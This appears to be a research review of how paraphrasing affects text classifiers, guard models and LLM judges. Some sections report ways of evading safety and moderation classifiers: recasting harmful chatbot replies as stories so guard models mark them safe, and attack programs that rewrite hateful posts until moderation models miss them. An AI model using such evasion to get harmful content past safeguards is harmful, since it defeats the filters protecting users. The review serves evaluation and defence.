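Having people read thousands of rewordings is expensive, so researchers now often ask a language model whether each one means the same as the original. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write paraphrases of questions and to check them, and also tested it as one of their 13 models. If GPT-4.1 mini fails to detect a difference between two questions, it will label them as equivalent and probably also answer both the same way. A model that detects the difference may change its answer and look inconsistent.

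A second filter kept only pairs in which an entailment classifier labelled each question as implying the other. This makes the check somewhat more independent, but entailment classifiers are themselves sensitive to phrasing, as the PaRTE tests showed.

Faghih and colleagues also had five people check about 1,250 pairs. Their judgements matched the automatic decision on 92.4% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the question set. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports the same number of pairs for three of the four sets and the same agreement rates for two, so it is probably not independent confirmation. It also explains that these percentages measure how often people agreed with the automatic checks, not how often they agreed with each other.

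Even when agreement is high, some paraphrases may change the meaning, and a set flip rate magnifies these errors because one bad paraphrase can make a whole set count as flipped. Agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. If all the pairs people checked there had passed the filters, about 7.6% of the accepted paraphrases changed the problem's meaning. With eight paraphrases per problem and errors spread at random, about 47% of the sets (1 − 0.924⁸) would contain at least one bad paraphrase. GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers in 15% of the sets, so bad paraphrases could in principle explain all of these cases.

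Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved, and the comparison suggests how much this stricter checking matters. The table shows how often the grade of a model's original answer differed from the model's most common grade across all wordings.

| Model | Checked by GPT-4.1 mini (%) | Also checked by GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.66 | 1.35 |
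| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70 | 12.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.68 | 13.10 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.70 | 18.78 |

The stricter check barely changed the results for the weaker models, but it removed between a quarter and a half of the differences for the three strongest in the table. Some of this may be because the sets shrank from an average of 8.4 paraphrases to 7.3, but the pattern still makes sense. If bad paraphrases change one answer in a hundred, they hardly affect the result for a model that changes 15 answers, but they account for half the changes of a model that changes two. The steadier a classifier is, the more carefully researchers have to check their rewordings. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate under both checks, so its role in approving the paraphrases probably doesn't explain its good result.

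Other studies validate their judges less convincingly. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a language model found only five failures among 2,400 rewordings (0.2%). The judge and human raters agreed on 94% of the judgements compared, which is good, but the remaining 6% is about 30 times the reported failure rate, so the comparison can't confirm that the true rate is so low. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to check paraphrases of models' written reasoning, and it approved 92% to 98% of them. The researchers say they inspected the discrepancies by hand. Reading the rejected paraphrases can show where the judge was too strict, but not where it approved bad ones.

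An LLM judge's verdict may also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rephrasing the instructions often led to inconsistent verdicts. There is better evidence than in most studies that these rephrasings kept the meaning, because human reviewers checked them and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.78).

### Which failure rates hold up?

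Whether the rewordings from word-substitution searches keep enough of the meaning depends on what the success rate is meant to measure. TextFooler flipped BERT's label on 87% of short film reviews. Annotators found that the correct label still applied to 69% of the altered reviews in a study by Xu and colleagues and to 86% in one by Dyrmishi and colleagues. At those rates, TextFooler caused a real mistake on about 60% to 75% of the reviews. If the altered review must also mean the same as the original, the stricter search by Morris and colleagues suggests a figure closer to 11%.

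The claim that harmless synonyms can flip nearly any label is therefore too strong, but someone willing to change some details can get most short reviews mislabelled, at least by a classifier like BERT. That is enough for many attackers. A person who wants to get an insult past a filter needs the target to recognise it as an insult, but doesn't need an exact paraphrase.

Classifiers also make genuine mistakes on collections from which people have removed the bad texts. Only 5% to 10% of the word-level candidates made it into AdvGLUE, but classifiers got many of those wrong.

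The rates for ordinary rewording are more reliable where people read the texts. They did so for PaRTE, where 8% to 17% of predictions changed, for RoBERTa's results on ParaNLU, and for FLUKE, whose annotators labelled every changed text again. The comparison of 34 models on multiple-choice questions is less reliable because nobody checked its paraphrases by hand, and a single bad one is enough to make a model look inconsistent. For the automatic tests by Cho and colleagues, the corrected failure rate of about 11% is a better guide than the original 18%.

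## How steady are moderation, safety and misinformation classifiers?

The tests described so far mostly used film reviews, news stories and reasoning problems, where a wrong label harms nobody. Researchers have also tested classifiers that screen chatbot replies or detect hateful posts and false news, though often on small samples. The clearest pattern, noted earlier, is that guard models' confident "unsafe" labels flip under paraphrasing far more often than their confident "safe" ones.

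### Guard models

Pinneri and Louizos, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, tested two sizes each of Meta's LLaMA Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for hate speech research. Qwen then reworded each reply and discarded rewordings it judged to differ in meaning. The guard models scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5.

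The table gives the set flip rates, in percent, from before Pinneri and Louizos retrained the models to give steadier scores. The rates are grouped by the score of the original reply.

| Guard model | Unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Safe (0.75 to 1) | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 44.5 |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 50.9 |
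| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 27.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 28.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 29.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 35.0 |

The published average weights the three bands equally, however few replies each contains, so it isn't the rate an operator would see on real traffic. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the average is (50.0 + 83.3 + 0.25) / 3, or 44.5%.

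Pinneri and Louizos also report the rates on either side of the threshold, which allow a more realistic estimate. For LLaMA Guard 8B, at least one rewording flipped the label of 59.1% of the originals that scored below 0.5, but only 0.54% of the others. If a share s of a service's replies scores below 0.5,

overall set flip rate = s × 59.1% + (1 − s) × 0.54%

If 2% of replies score as unsafe, the overall rate of label changes is 1.7%, and if 20% do, it is about 12%. Three quarters of all replies would have to score as unsafe for the rate to reach 44.5%. But a low overall rate should give the operator little reassurance, because the labels that trigger a block change most often.

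Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many replies fell in the unsafe band. The percentages seem to come from small counts, since 35.71% is 5 out of 14 and 53.12% is 17 out of 32, though multiples such as 10 out of 28 would fit too. For 5 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 61%. The results are evidence that "unsafe" labels often flip, but they are too imprecise to rank the models.

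A flip in the unsafe band may also correct a false alarm, where the guard model had given a harmless reply a low score. Unsafe scores were probably rare in this test, so false alarms could make up much of the band.

### Is the opening example a paraphrase?

The study opens with a false alarm of this kind, in which a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The rewording changes the meaning, since the first sentence gives no reason and could be a reply to a harmless question, while the second implies that the request was dangerous. But the change is label-preserving, because both sentences are harmless refusals that should be labelled "safe", so the score of 0.41 leads to a mistake.

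Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand and paired them with many requests. LLaMA Guard 8B gave every refusal a high average score, between 0.96 and 0.999. But "Hmm, let's talk about something else!", which averaged 0.98, scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal after at least one request. A guard model can therefore accept a wording almost every time and still reject it after a particular request.

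The automatic paraphrases are less trustworthy because they can change the meaning. LLaMA Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, but the second sentence allows authorized people in. Another reply called for keeping people with mental disabilities out of society. Its score rose from 0.26 to 0.87 in a paraphrase that still recommended separating them, supposedly for their own protection. This looks like a genuine classifier failure.

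Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard for closeness in meaning. Raising the filter's confidence threshold to near certainty increased this to 92%, but the filter then accepted only 6.5% of the pairs that met the standard. About three quarters of the test pairs were not close in meaning, so the filter probably did better, though by an unknown amount, on sentences that a language model had written as paraphrases.

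The flip rate of under 1% for confidently safe replies applies only to ordinary rewording. When the researchers had replies rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, the labels of between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe originals flipped. Pirate talk is rare in real conversations with chatbots, but legal language is common.

### Rewriting the text that a judge grades

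*Know Thy Judge* (2025) gives better evidence that guard models miss harmful content because of its style, since it compares their labels with human judgements. A language model rewrote chatbot replies in different styles, which had almost no effect on how people judged them. But when the replies were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful ones that guard models marked as safe rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard.

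LLaMA Guard, by contrast, marked 6 percentage points more of the harmless replies as unsafe. Bullet points made all four classifiers slightly more accurate. All these figures are net changes.

General language models also serve as judges of safety. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on three collections of texts:

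- **HarmBench:** does a reply to a harmful request break the safety rules?
- **FORTRESS:** does a reply help with a threat to national security or public safety?
- **Persuade:** what grade from 1 to 6 does a school essay deserve?

GPT-4o mini reworded the texts, and people reviewed the new versions. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected label or grade, as a percentage averaged over the four judges.

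| Change to the text | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical repeats) | 68.2 | 83.3 | 37.5 |
| Paraphrase | 71.7 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Blank lines, spaces or indents (three tests) | 50.0 to 61.7 | 72.5 to 82.5 | 35.0 to 52.5 |
| Rewritten so that the correct label reverses | 63.3 | 50.0 | not tested |

Paraphrasing appeared to make the judges less reliable only on FORTRESS. On the other two collections, they did at least as well on paraphrases as on identical repeats. With about ten texts per test, the 26-point gap on FORTRESS amounts to two or three texts for each judge, which is enough to justify a larger test but too few for a reliable estimate.

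Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes lower scores more than paraphrases do. This is true of HarmBench and Persuade, but on FORTRESS paraphrases had the lower score. The essay scores were also low because the judges often missed the expected grade even when nothing had changed.

The judges also reacted too little. When a reply changed enough to reverse the correct label, they gave the new label only 50% to 63% of the time.

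### Hate speech

A classifier's accuracy on a large collection of posts doesn't show which wordings it gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore created 29 tests, each for one kind of hateful or harmless content. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people, and had annotators check the examples. The tests revealed serious weaknesses in two commercial products and in fine-tuned classifiers that were close to the best at the time.

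HateCheck pairs hateful wordings with harmless ones that use similar words. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the examples "I hate women", which is hateful, and "I hate pizza", which isn't. A harder case is a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. Because the correct labels are known, such tests can expose a classifier that reacts to hostile words regardless of context or misses hate in unfamiliar wording. They don't measure how often rewording a text changes the classifier's decision, since most of the texts aren't rewordings of one another.

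In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 study of hateful texts written by language models. They tested nine newer and older classifiers, including Perspective API and OpenAI's current moderation model. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the hateful texts and raises few false alarms. The nine classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the original study's machine-written texts, but none exceeded 0.66 on posts written by people.

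For Perspective and OpenAI's model, the F1 score fell quickly on either side of the best threshold, which suggests that many texts score in the middle of the range. A small change in wording could reverse the decision on those texts.

A single word can also have too much influence. Among texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 that were labelled hateful and 508 that were labelled not hateful, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Becker and colleagues suspect that the thresholds they chose partly caused this, because the problem did not appear in the original study's results. The labels came from GPT-5 mini, which agreed with people on 88% of a sample, so some of the 508 may have been hateful after all, though the one quoted probably wasn't.

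### Deliberate attacks on hate-speech classifiers

Becker and colleagues also ran several attack programs on 120 hateful texts that three classifiers had all flagged. Even the least effective program changed the label given by OpenAI's current model in 71% of cases. In a small check by hand, about 80% of the altered texts that received a new label were still as hateful as the originals. If that share is representative, the program caused the model to miss equally hateful versions of about 57% of the texts.

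The sample, taken from the earlier study, made attacks look easier than they were. The original researchers had selected texts that scored above 0.055 on OpenAI's older model, but counted an attack as successful if the score was below 0.37, so six of the 120 texts counted as successes before anyone changed their wording. When Becker and colleagues drew a new sample using the same threshold for both steps, attack success rates fell by an average of 6 percentage points, and the least effective program's rate against the current model fell from 71% to 67%.

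OpenAI's current model was slightly steadier than the older one. Most attack success rates were lower, typically by about 5 percentage points. The largest improvement, 13 points, was against a word-substitution attack that could not change the names of the targeted groups. That is a good sign, because a text that still names its target is more likely to still be hate speech.

Machine paraphrasing often removed the hate. Becker and colleagues read ten paraphrases that Perspective no longer flagged. Five no longer targeted the same group, and four were no longer hateful. The success rate of paraphrasing at evading Perspective therefore greatly overstates how often Perspective was wrong.

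### When the rewording is a dialect

Speakers of different dialects often express the same meaning with different words and grammar. If those differences change a moderation classifier's decisions, its mistakes repeatedly affect the same people.

The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two 2019 studies of dialect bias. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five predicted abuse more often in African American English than in Standard American English.

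The studies compared different tweets, not rewordings of the same tweet, so neither result is a flip rate, and part of the gap could come from what people said instead of how they said it. But Sap and colleagues also showed that annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect. The wording was the same either way, so some of the "offensive" labels in the training data probably reflected the annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect.

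*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct test by pairing texts in African American Language with versions in mainstream English. It tested reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. These models often scored the African American Language version lower, and their agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on average for such texts. Reward models don't assign labels, but a similar drop in a classifier's score can change its label. FLUKE's Singlish test, which also rewrote existing texts, found such label changes directly.

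An average error rate can hide differences between dialects. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in mainstream English and 10% of those in African American English. If one in ten harmless posts is in African American English, the overall false-alarm rate is 5.5%, which is close to the mainstream rate even though harmless posts in African American English are flagged twice as often. A platform can only discover this by measuring the rate for each dialect separately.

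### Misinformation

People who spread false news also have a reason to reword a post that a platform has blocked. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a set of tests called BODEGA to measure how often this could work. It covers four tasks:

- **Partisan news:** does an article come from a strongly partisan source?
- **Propaganda:** does a sentence use a propaganda technique, such as appealing to patriotism?
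- **Fact checking:** does evidence from Wikipedia support a claim or refute it?
- **Rumours:** does a thread on Twitter start from a rumour?

In one example, a classifier labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. After a program changed "Despite" to "Given", the classifier labelled it as not propaganda by a narrow margin. The change alters the logic of the sentence, but the loaded word "hysteria" remains, so the original label still seems right.

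BODEGA gives each altered text a score with three parts:

score = label change × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

The label change is 1 if the label flips and 0 if it doesn't. A program called BLEURT rates the similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. The similarity of characters is 1 minus a fraction: the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. An attack's final score is the average over all texts, including those whose labels it failed to flip.

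The same score can therefore describe very different attacks. One program scored 0.25 on partisan news by flipping 33% of the labels with slight changes that kept the texts fairly close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.78. Another scored 0.25 on rumours by flipping 62% of the labels, but the average similarity was only 0.42, so many of the altered threads probably no longer meant the same thing.

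To check the automatic scores, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task for one combination of attack program and classifier. They judged that 82.5% of these texts kept enough of the original meaning, with results ranging from 20 of 20 for propaganda sentences to 12 of 20 for rumour threads. One changed word rarely matters in a long news article, which repeats its message, but the first post in a rumour thread may be the only one that states the rumour. The overall share would probably be lower in a random sample, since these were the highest-scoring texts.

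### Are larger misinformation classifiers steadier?

Przybyła and colleagues compared BERT with two versions of Gemma, a newer and much larger Google model, all fine-tuned for the four tasks. The table gives the highest score that any attack program achieved, so a lower score means a steadier classifier. The last two columns count only attacks that made the classifier accept misinformation it had originally caught.

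| Task | BERT, any flip | Gemma 7B, any flip | BERT, misinformation accepted | Gemma 7B, misinformation accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern language models are often easier to attack than smaller ones, by up to 27%. That figure is the relative increase in a combined score, from 0.41 to 0.52 in fact checking, so it doesn't mean that 27% more attacks succeeded.

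The results for misinformation support their conclusion in three of the four tasks, though the differences in propaganda and rumours are small. If every flip is counted, Gemma 7B was steadier than BERT on partisan news and propaganda and about equal on rumours. The models differed in training as well as size, because the researchers fine-tuned BERT in full but used a method for Gemma that adjusts only a small number of parameters. The comparison still shows that a more accurate model isn't necessarily steadier. In fact checking, Gemma 7B had an F1 score of 0.97 against BERT's 0.94, but was easier to attack.

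### Fake news after a machine paraphrase

BODEGA's programs search for a version of a text that changes the classifier's label. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) instead had three language models (GPT, Llama and Pegasus) paraphrase real and fake news without targeting any classifier. They then measured the accuracy of 17 classifiers, from simple statistical methods to fine-tuned language models.

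On news about COVID-19, all 17 classifiers were less accurate on the paraphrases. BERT's accuracy was 93.0% on the originals, 92.2% on GPT's paraphrases, 90.2% on Llama's and 87.7% on Pegasus's. These drops are small compared with those from a deliberate search for wording that causes errors. Pegasus's paraphrases reduced accuracy the most, but they were also the least similar to the originals by an automatic measure, so some of the difference may come from changes in meaning.

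Das and Dodge say that paraphrasing makes fake news harder to detect. But their accuracy figures combine real and fake news, so they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from fake stories classified as real and how much from real stories classified as fake.

The second collection, LIAR, contains short statements by politicians, each with one of six labels ranging from "true" to "pants-fire". The classifiers labelled only 18% to 27% of the original statements correctly, while random guessing would get about 17% right. Paraphrasing made some classifiers worse and others better, but their original accuracy was too low for these results to show whether paraphrasing matters.

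Das and Dodge suggest that paraphrases may mislead classifiers by changing the sentiment. BERT correctly labelled one fake story about COVID-19 misinformation that contained words such as "hoax", but not Llama's more positive version. To measure such changes, they subtract the paraphrase's sentiment from the original's:

S = (P₁ − N₁) − (P₂ − N₂)

P and N are a sentiment classifier's positive and negative scores, with subscript 1 for the original and 2 for the paraphrase. The original story scored 0.01 positive and 0.58 negative, and the paraphrase scored 0.21 positive and 0.08 negative. S is therefore (0.01 − 0.58) − (0.21 − 0.08) = −0.70, which means the classifier rated the paraphrase as clearly more positive than the original.

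Shifts this large were uncommon. Among GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 news, about 7% had an S above 0.5 in either direction, and fewer than 1% had an S above 1. Some of these paraphrases scored high for similarity of meaning, which is another reason not to rely on such scores alone. But Das and Dodge measured sentiment with another classifier and looked closely at only a couple of misclassified examples, so their evidence supports sentiment only as a possible cause, which is how they present it. The classifier should still label a fake story as fake when a paraphrase changes its tone but not its facts.

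### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text are an exception, because the correct label depends on who or what wrote the text, not on what it means. If a language model paraphrases a person's essay, a change of label from "written by a person" may be correct even if the meaning stays the same.

Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, tested 11 detectors of machine-written text on paraphrased text. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks two texts correctly, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detector scored 0.91 when distinguishing human originals from machine-written text that a language model had paraphrased three times. When both texts were machine paraphrases and the task was to identify the one a person had originally written, it scored only 0.75, and most of the others scored close to 0.5.

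## How much does the wording of the instruction matter?

Rewording a prompted classifier's instruction can change the label it assigns to the same text. Early reports suggested that this effect was very large. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding that formatting choices alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tests. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that marking the answer options with "(1)" instead of "A:" completely reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

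Both examples concern layout more than wording. Later studies trace much of the effect to how researchers read the models' answers and to prompts that contained no instructions. A smaller effect remains, and it changes individual labels more than overall accuracy.

### How much of it comes from the scoring?

Hua and colleagues tested seven language models on six sets of questions, with twelve versions of the instructions for each set. GPT-4o wrote the versions, which differed in wording, in the format of the answer options and in how they asked for a reply. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning rather than labelling, though choosing between A, B, C and D is similar to choosing a label.

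In a common scoring method, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. If the instruction leads the model to begin with "The answer is", none of the letters is a likely next word, and the program may pick a different letter from the one the model would have gone on to write. Hua and colleagues instead let the models write their answers and used another language model to compare these with the correct ones.

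The spread in accuracy depended heavily on the scoring method. When the program compared letters, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model read the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range for this method as 17 points, but twelve results with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.

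The better method can work without a language model. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised different ways of writing the same formula gave equally steady results.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of the scoring, but their own manual check supports a weaker conclusion. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each dataset, under all twelve versions of the prompt. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some versions and wrong under others. On ARC-Challenge the share was 14%, although Gemma's overall accuracy hardly changed.

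### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute prompt sensitivity to the prompts used. Many earlier studies used what they call minimal prompts. One consists of a film review followed by "All in all, the film was", which the model has to continue. It doesn't tell the model to judge the sentiment or to choose between "positive" and "negative", whereas a full instruction states the task and lists the labels.

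They compared ten prompts of each kind on three tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment, classifying news stories from the AG News collection by topic (world, sports, business or technology), and answering multiple-choice exam questions. They used three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version trained only to continue text and a tuned version also trained to follow instructions.

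The table gives selected average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets. A program chose the label with the highest probability. For the last column, the researchers added two labelled examples per class to the minimal prompts.

| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Full instructions | Minimal prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base, film reviews | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) | 75.1 (20.0) |
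| Llama 3.1 8B tuned, exam questions | 51.2 (20.7) | 68.9 (0.7) | 66.7 (2.4) |
| Llama 2 13B base, news topics | 60.5 (7.6) | 49.4 (3.8) | 76.8 (1.3) |
| Llama 2 13B tuned, news topics | 61.6 (3.8) | 70.4 (1.3) | 75.5 (1.4) |

Stating the task removed nearly all of the variation on the exam questions. News topics were an exception, since all three base models did worse with full instructions than with minimal prompts. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and the models but don't identify a cause. The tuned version of Llama 2, however, did better with full instructions, and most people use tuned models.

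Examples usually helped the minimal prompts a lot, though the first row of the table shows that they could also make results less steady. With full instructions, they made almost no difference on film reviews or news. The base version of Llama 2 scored 49.44% on news without examples and 49.41% with them. The paper doesn't explain why adding eight examples had such a surprisingly small effect. On the exam questions, examples raised the same model's score from 41.6% to 57.4%.

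Pecher and colleagues also found that models given minimal prompts assigned tiny probabilities to the labels. On the news stories, the base version of Llama 3.1 gave the four topics a combined probability of about 0.06%. With these prompts the model still labelled roughly two thirds to three quarters of the stories correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right, so the researchers go too far in describing choices based on such numbers as more or less random.

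Good instructions don't remove the problem for every model. When the models had to write out the label, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 averaged 91.3% on film reviews with full instructions, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. The tuned version of the smaller Llama 3.2 averaged 71.1%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. Adding the markers that normally separate the user's message from the reply in this model's prompt format raised its average to 87.3% and cut the standard deviation to 3.7 points. Someone who saw only the result without the markers might have blamed the wording for a problem caused mostly by their absence.

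### Two wordings of the same request

For *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared labels instead of accuracy. They gave 25 LLM judges 880 items from collections that people had already labelled. The judges had four tasks:

- **Factuality:** is a statement correct?
- **Coherence:** how well does a summary hold together, from 1 to 5?
- **Relevance:** which of two passages better answers a query?
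- **Preference:** which of two responses is better?

Two of the factuality instructions are the yes-or-no questions "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge labelled every item twice under one wording and twice under another, so the researchers could subtract the rate at which labels changed even when the wording stayed the same. They ran all but one of the judges at a temperature of zero.

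In the table, a net loss of 0.181 means two wordings produced about 18 more disagreements per 100 items than two identical runs. The averages exclude judges whose decisions changed on more than 10% of identical repeats.

| Task | Judges counted | Net agreement lost | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | No |
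| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. The average loss exceeds 0.02 on all four tasks, but on all except coherence and factuality the excess could be due to chance. The 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and seven are Qwen models. Models from one vendor share much of their training, so a weakness shared by all seven Qwen models is not seven independent pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore group the judges by vendor, which widens the margin of error. Without this grouping, the excess would have seemed unlikely to be due to chance on all four tasks.

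Coherence lost so much agreement partly because it is scored on a five-step scale, where even a small shift, such as from 3 to 4, counts as a disagreement. Most of the disagreements were only one point apart. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "high" and everything else as "low", the net loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest loss of the four, but only about a third larger than the loss for factuality. Asking for two categories instead of five can therefore make the labels much more consistent.

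Wording affected some judges much more than others. On coherence, Llama 3 8B was fully consistent when the same instruction was repeated, but it gave the same rating on only 67% of items when the instruction was reworded. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figures were 90% and 84%. The effect did not shrink steadily with model size in Qwen3, the only family where the researchers could compare sizes. For factuality, the net loss was 0.060 for the 8B model, 0.042 for the 14B and 0.044 for the 32B. The study includes no OpenAI models.

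The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent program that sent it the items in batches of fifty. Through the agent program, its agreement between wordings on coherence fell from 79% to 56%, and its agreement between identical repeats fell from nearly 100% to 68%. Because the second figure fell further, the net loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the model had become less consistent by both measures.

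### Do the two instructions ask for the same thing?

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were hard-coded, although the paper said they came from existing benchmarks. In the comparison tasks the correct option always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One of the factuality instructions also reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that followed both instructions correctly would have given opposite answers and been counted as inconsistent.

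The new version draws its items from real collections, shows each pair of options in both orders, and includes an automatic check for reversed answers. But no independent person or model has rated the forty pairs of instructions as equivalent. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a check with language models, but they consider it circular and do not rely on it. They print all the instructions, so readers can judge the pairs themselves. "Factually correct" and "accurate" seem close enough to treat as equivalent. Judging coherence involves more discretion, and a small difference between two instructions might lead a careful human grader to give a 3 instead of a 4. Some of the 0.181 may therefore be a reasonable response to a slightly different request.

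*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from October 2026, does include ratings by people, and reports a much larger effect. It tested five models on five wordings of each judging instruction, for tasks such as grading answers and rating conversations. Agreement between the wordings was low, with a kappa of 0.24 according to the text and an average of 0.40 in the breakdown by task and model. Five identical runs had a kappa of 0.89. Ten people who graded material using the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80, so the rewording affected people far less than models.

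However, the people who compared the instructions gave them an average score of only 76 out of 100 for how closely the tasks matched. These people's close agreement with one another therefore shows only that the instructions were similar, not identical. In one pair, the first instruction has the judge decide whether a response is "understandable", and the second whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy response could be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

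The wording had little effect on how well the grades matched human ratings overall. On the three collections where the researchers could check, the original wording's correlation with human ratings was within 0.02 of the best alternative's. Comparisons between models were less reliable. When the judge graded four models' answers to factual questions, 43% of the models' rank positions changed between wordings, while none changed in one set of conversations.

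### Rewriting a safety policy

Weng and colleagues checked equivalence more strictly. Their judges read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decide whether the agent's behaviour was safe. The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways that should not matter:

- restructuring sentences, for example from active to passive
- replacing words, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from"
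- moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the front

Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including how strict it was, what it covered and which exceptions it allowed. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found no difference on any point. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest.

They also switched from a strict version of the policy to a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. The table gives excess flip rates, in percent, for the three rewrites, and all flips for the lenient policy.

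| Judge | Sentences restructured | Words replaced | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient policy | Repeat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0 | 6.3 |

Weng and colleagues highlight the 9.1% for DeepSeek as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, but their results also include 10.4% for Gemini. Moving the exceptions did the most harm to Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, even though the policy still allowed the same things. Just tidying the layout of a policy may therefore change several verdicts in a hundred.

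The judges clearly follow the content of the policy, although its wording adds errors of its own. Even for Gemini, the lenient policy flipped more than three times as many verdicts as the worst rewrite, and for DeepSeek it flipped almost eight times as many. Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 flips under the lenient policy went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should when a policy becomes more lenient. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's main conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and can't tell them apart.

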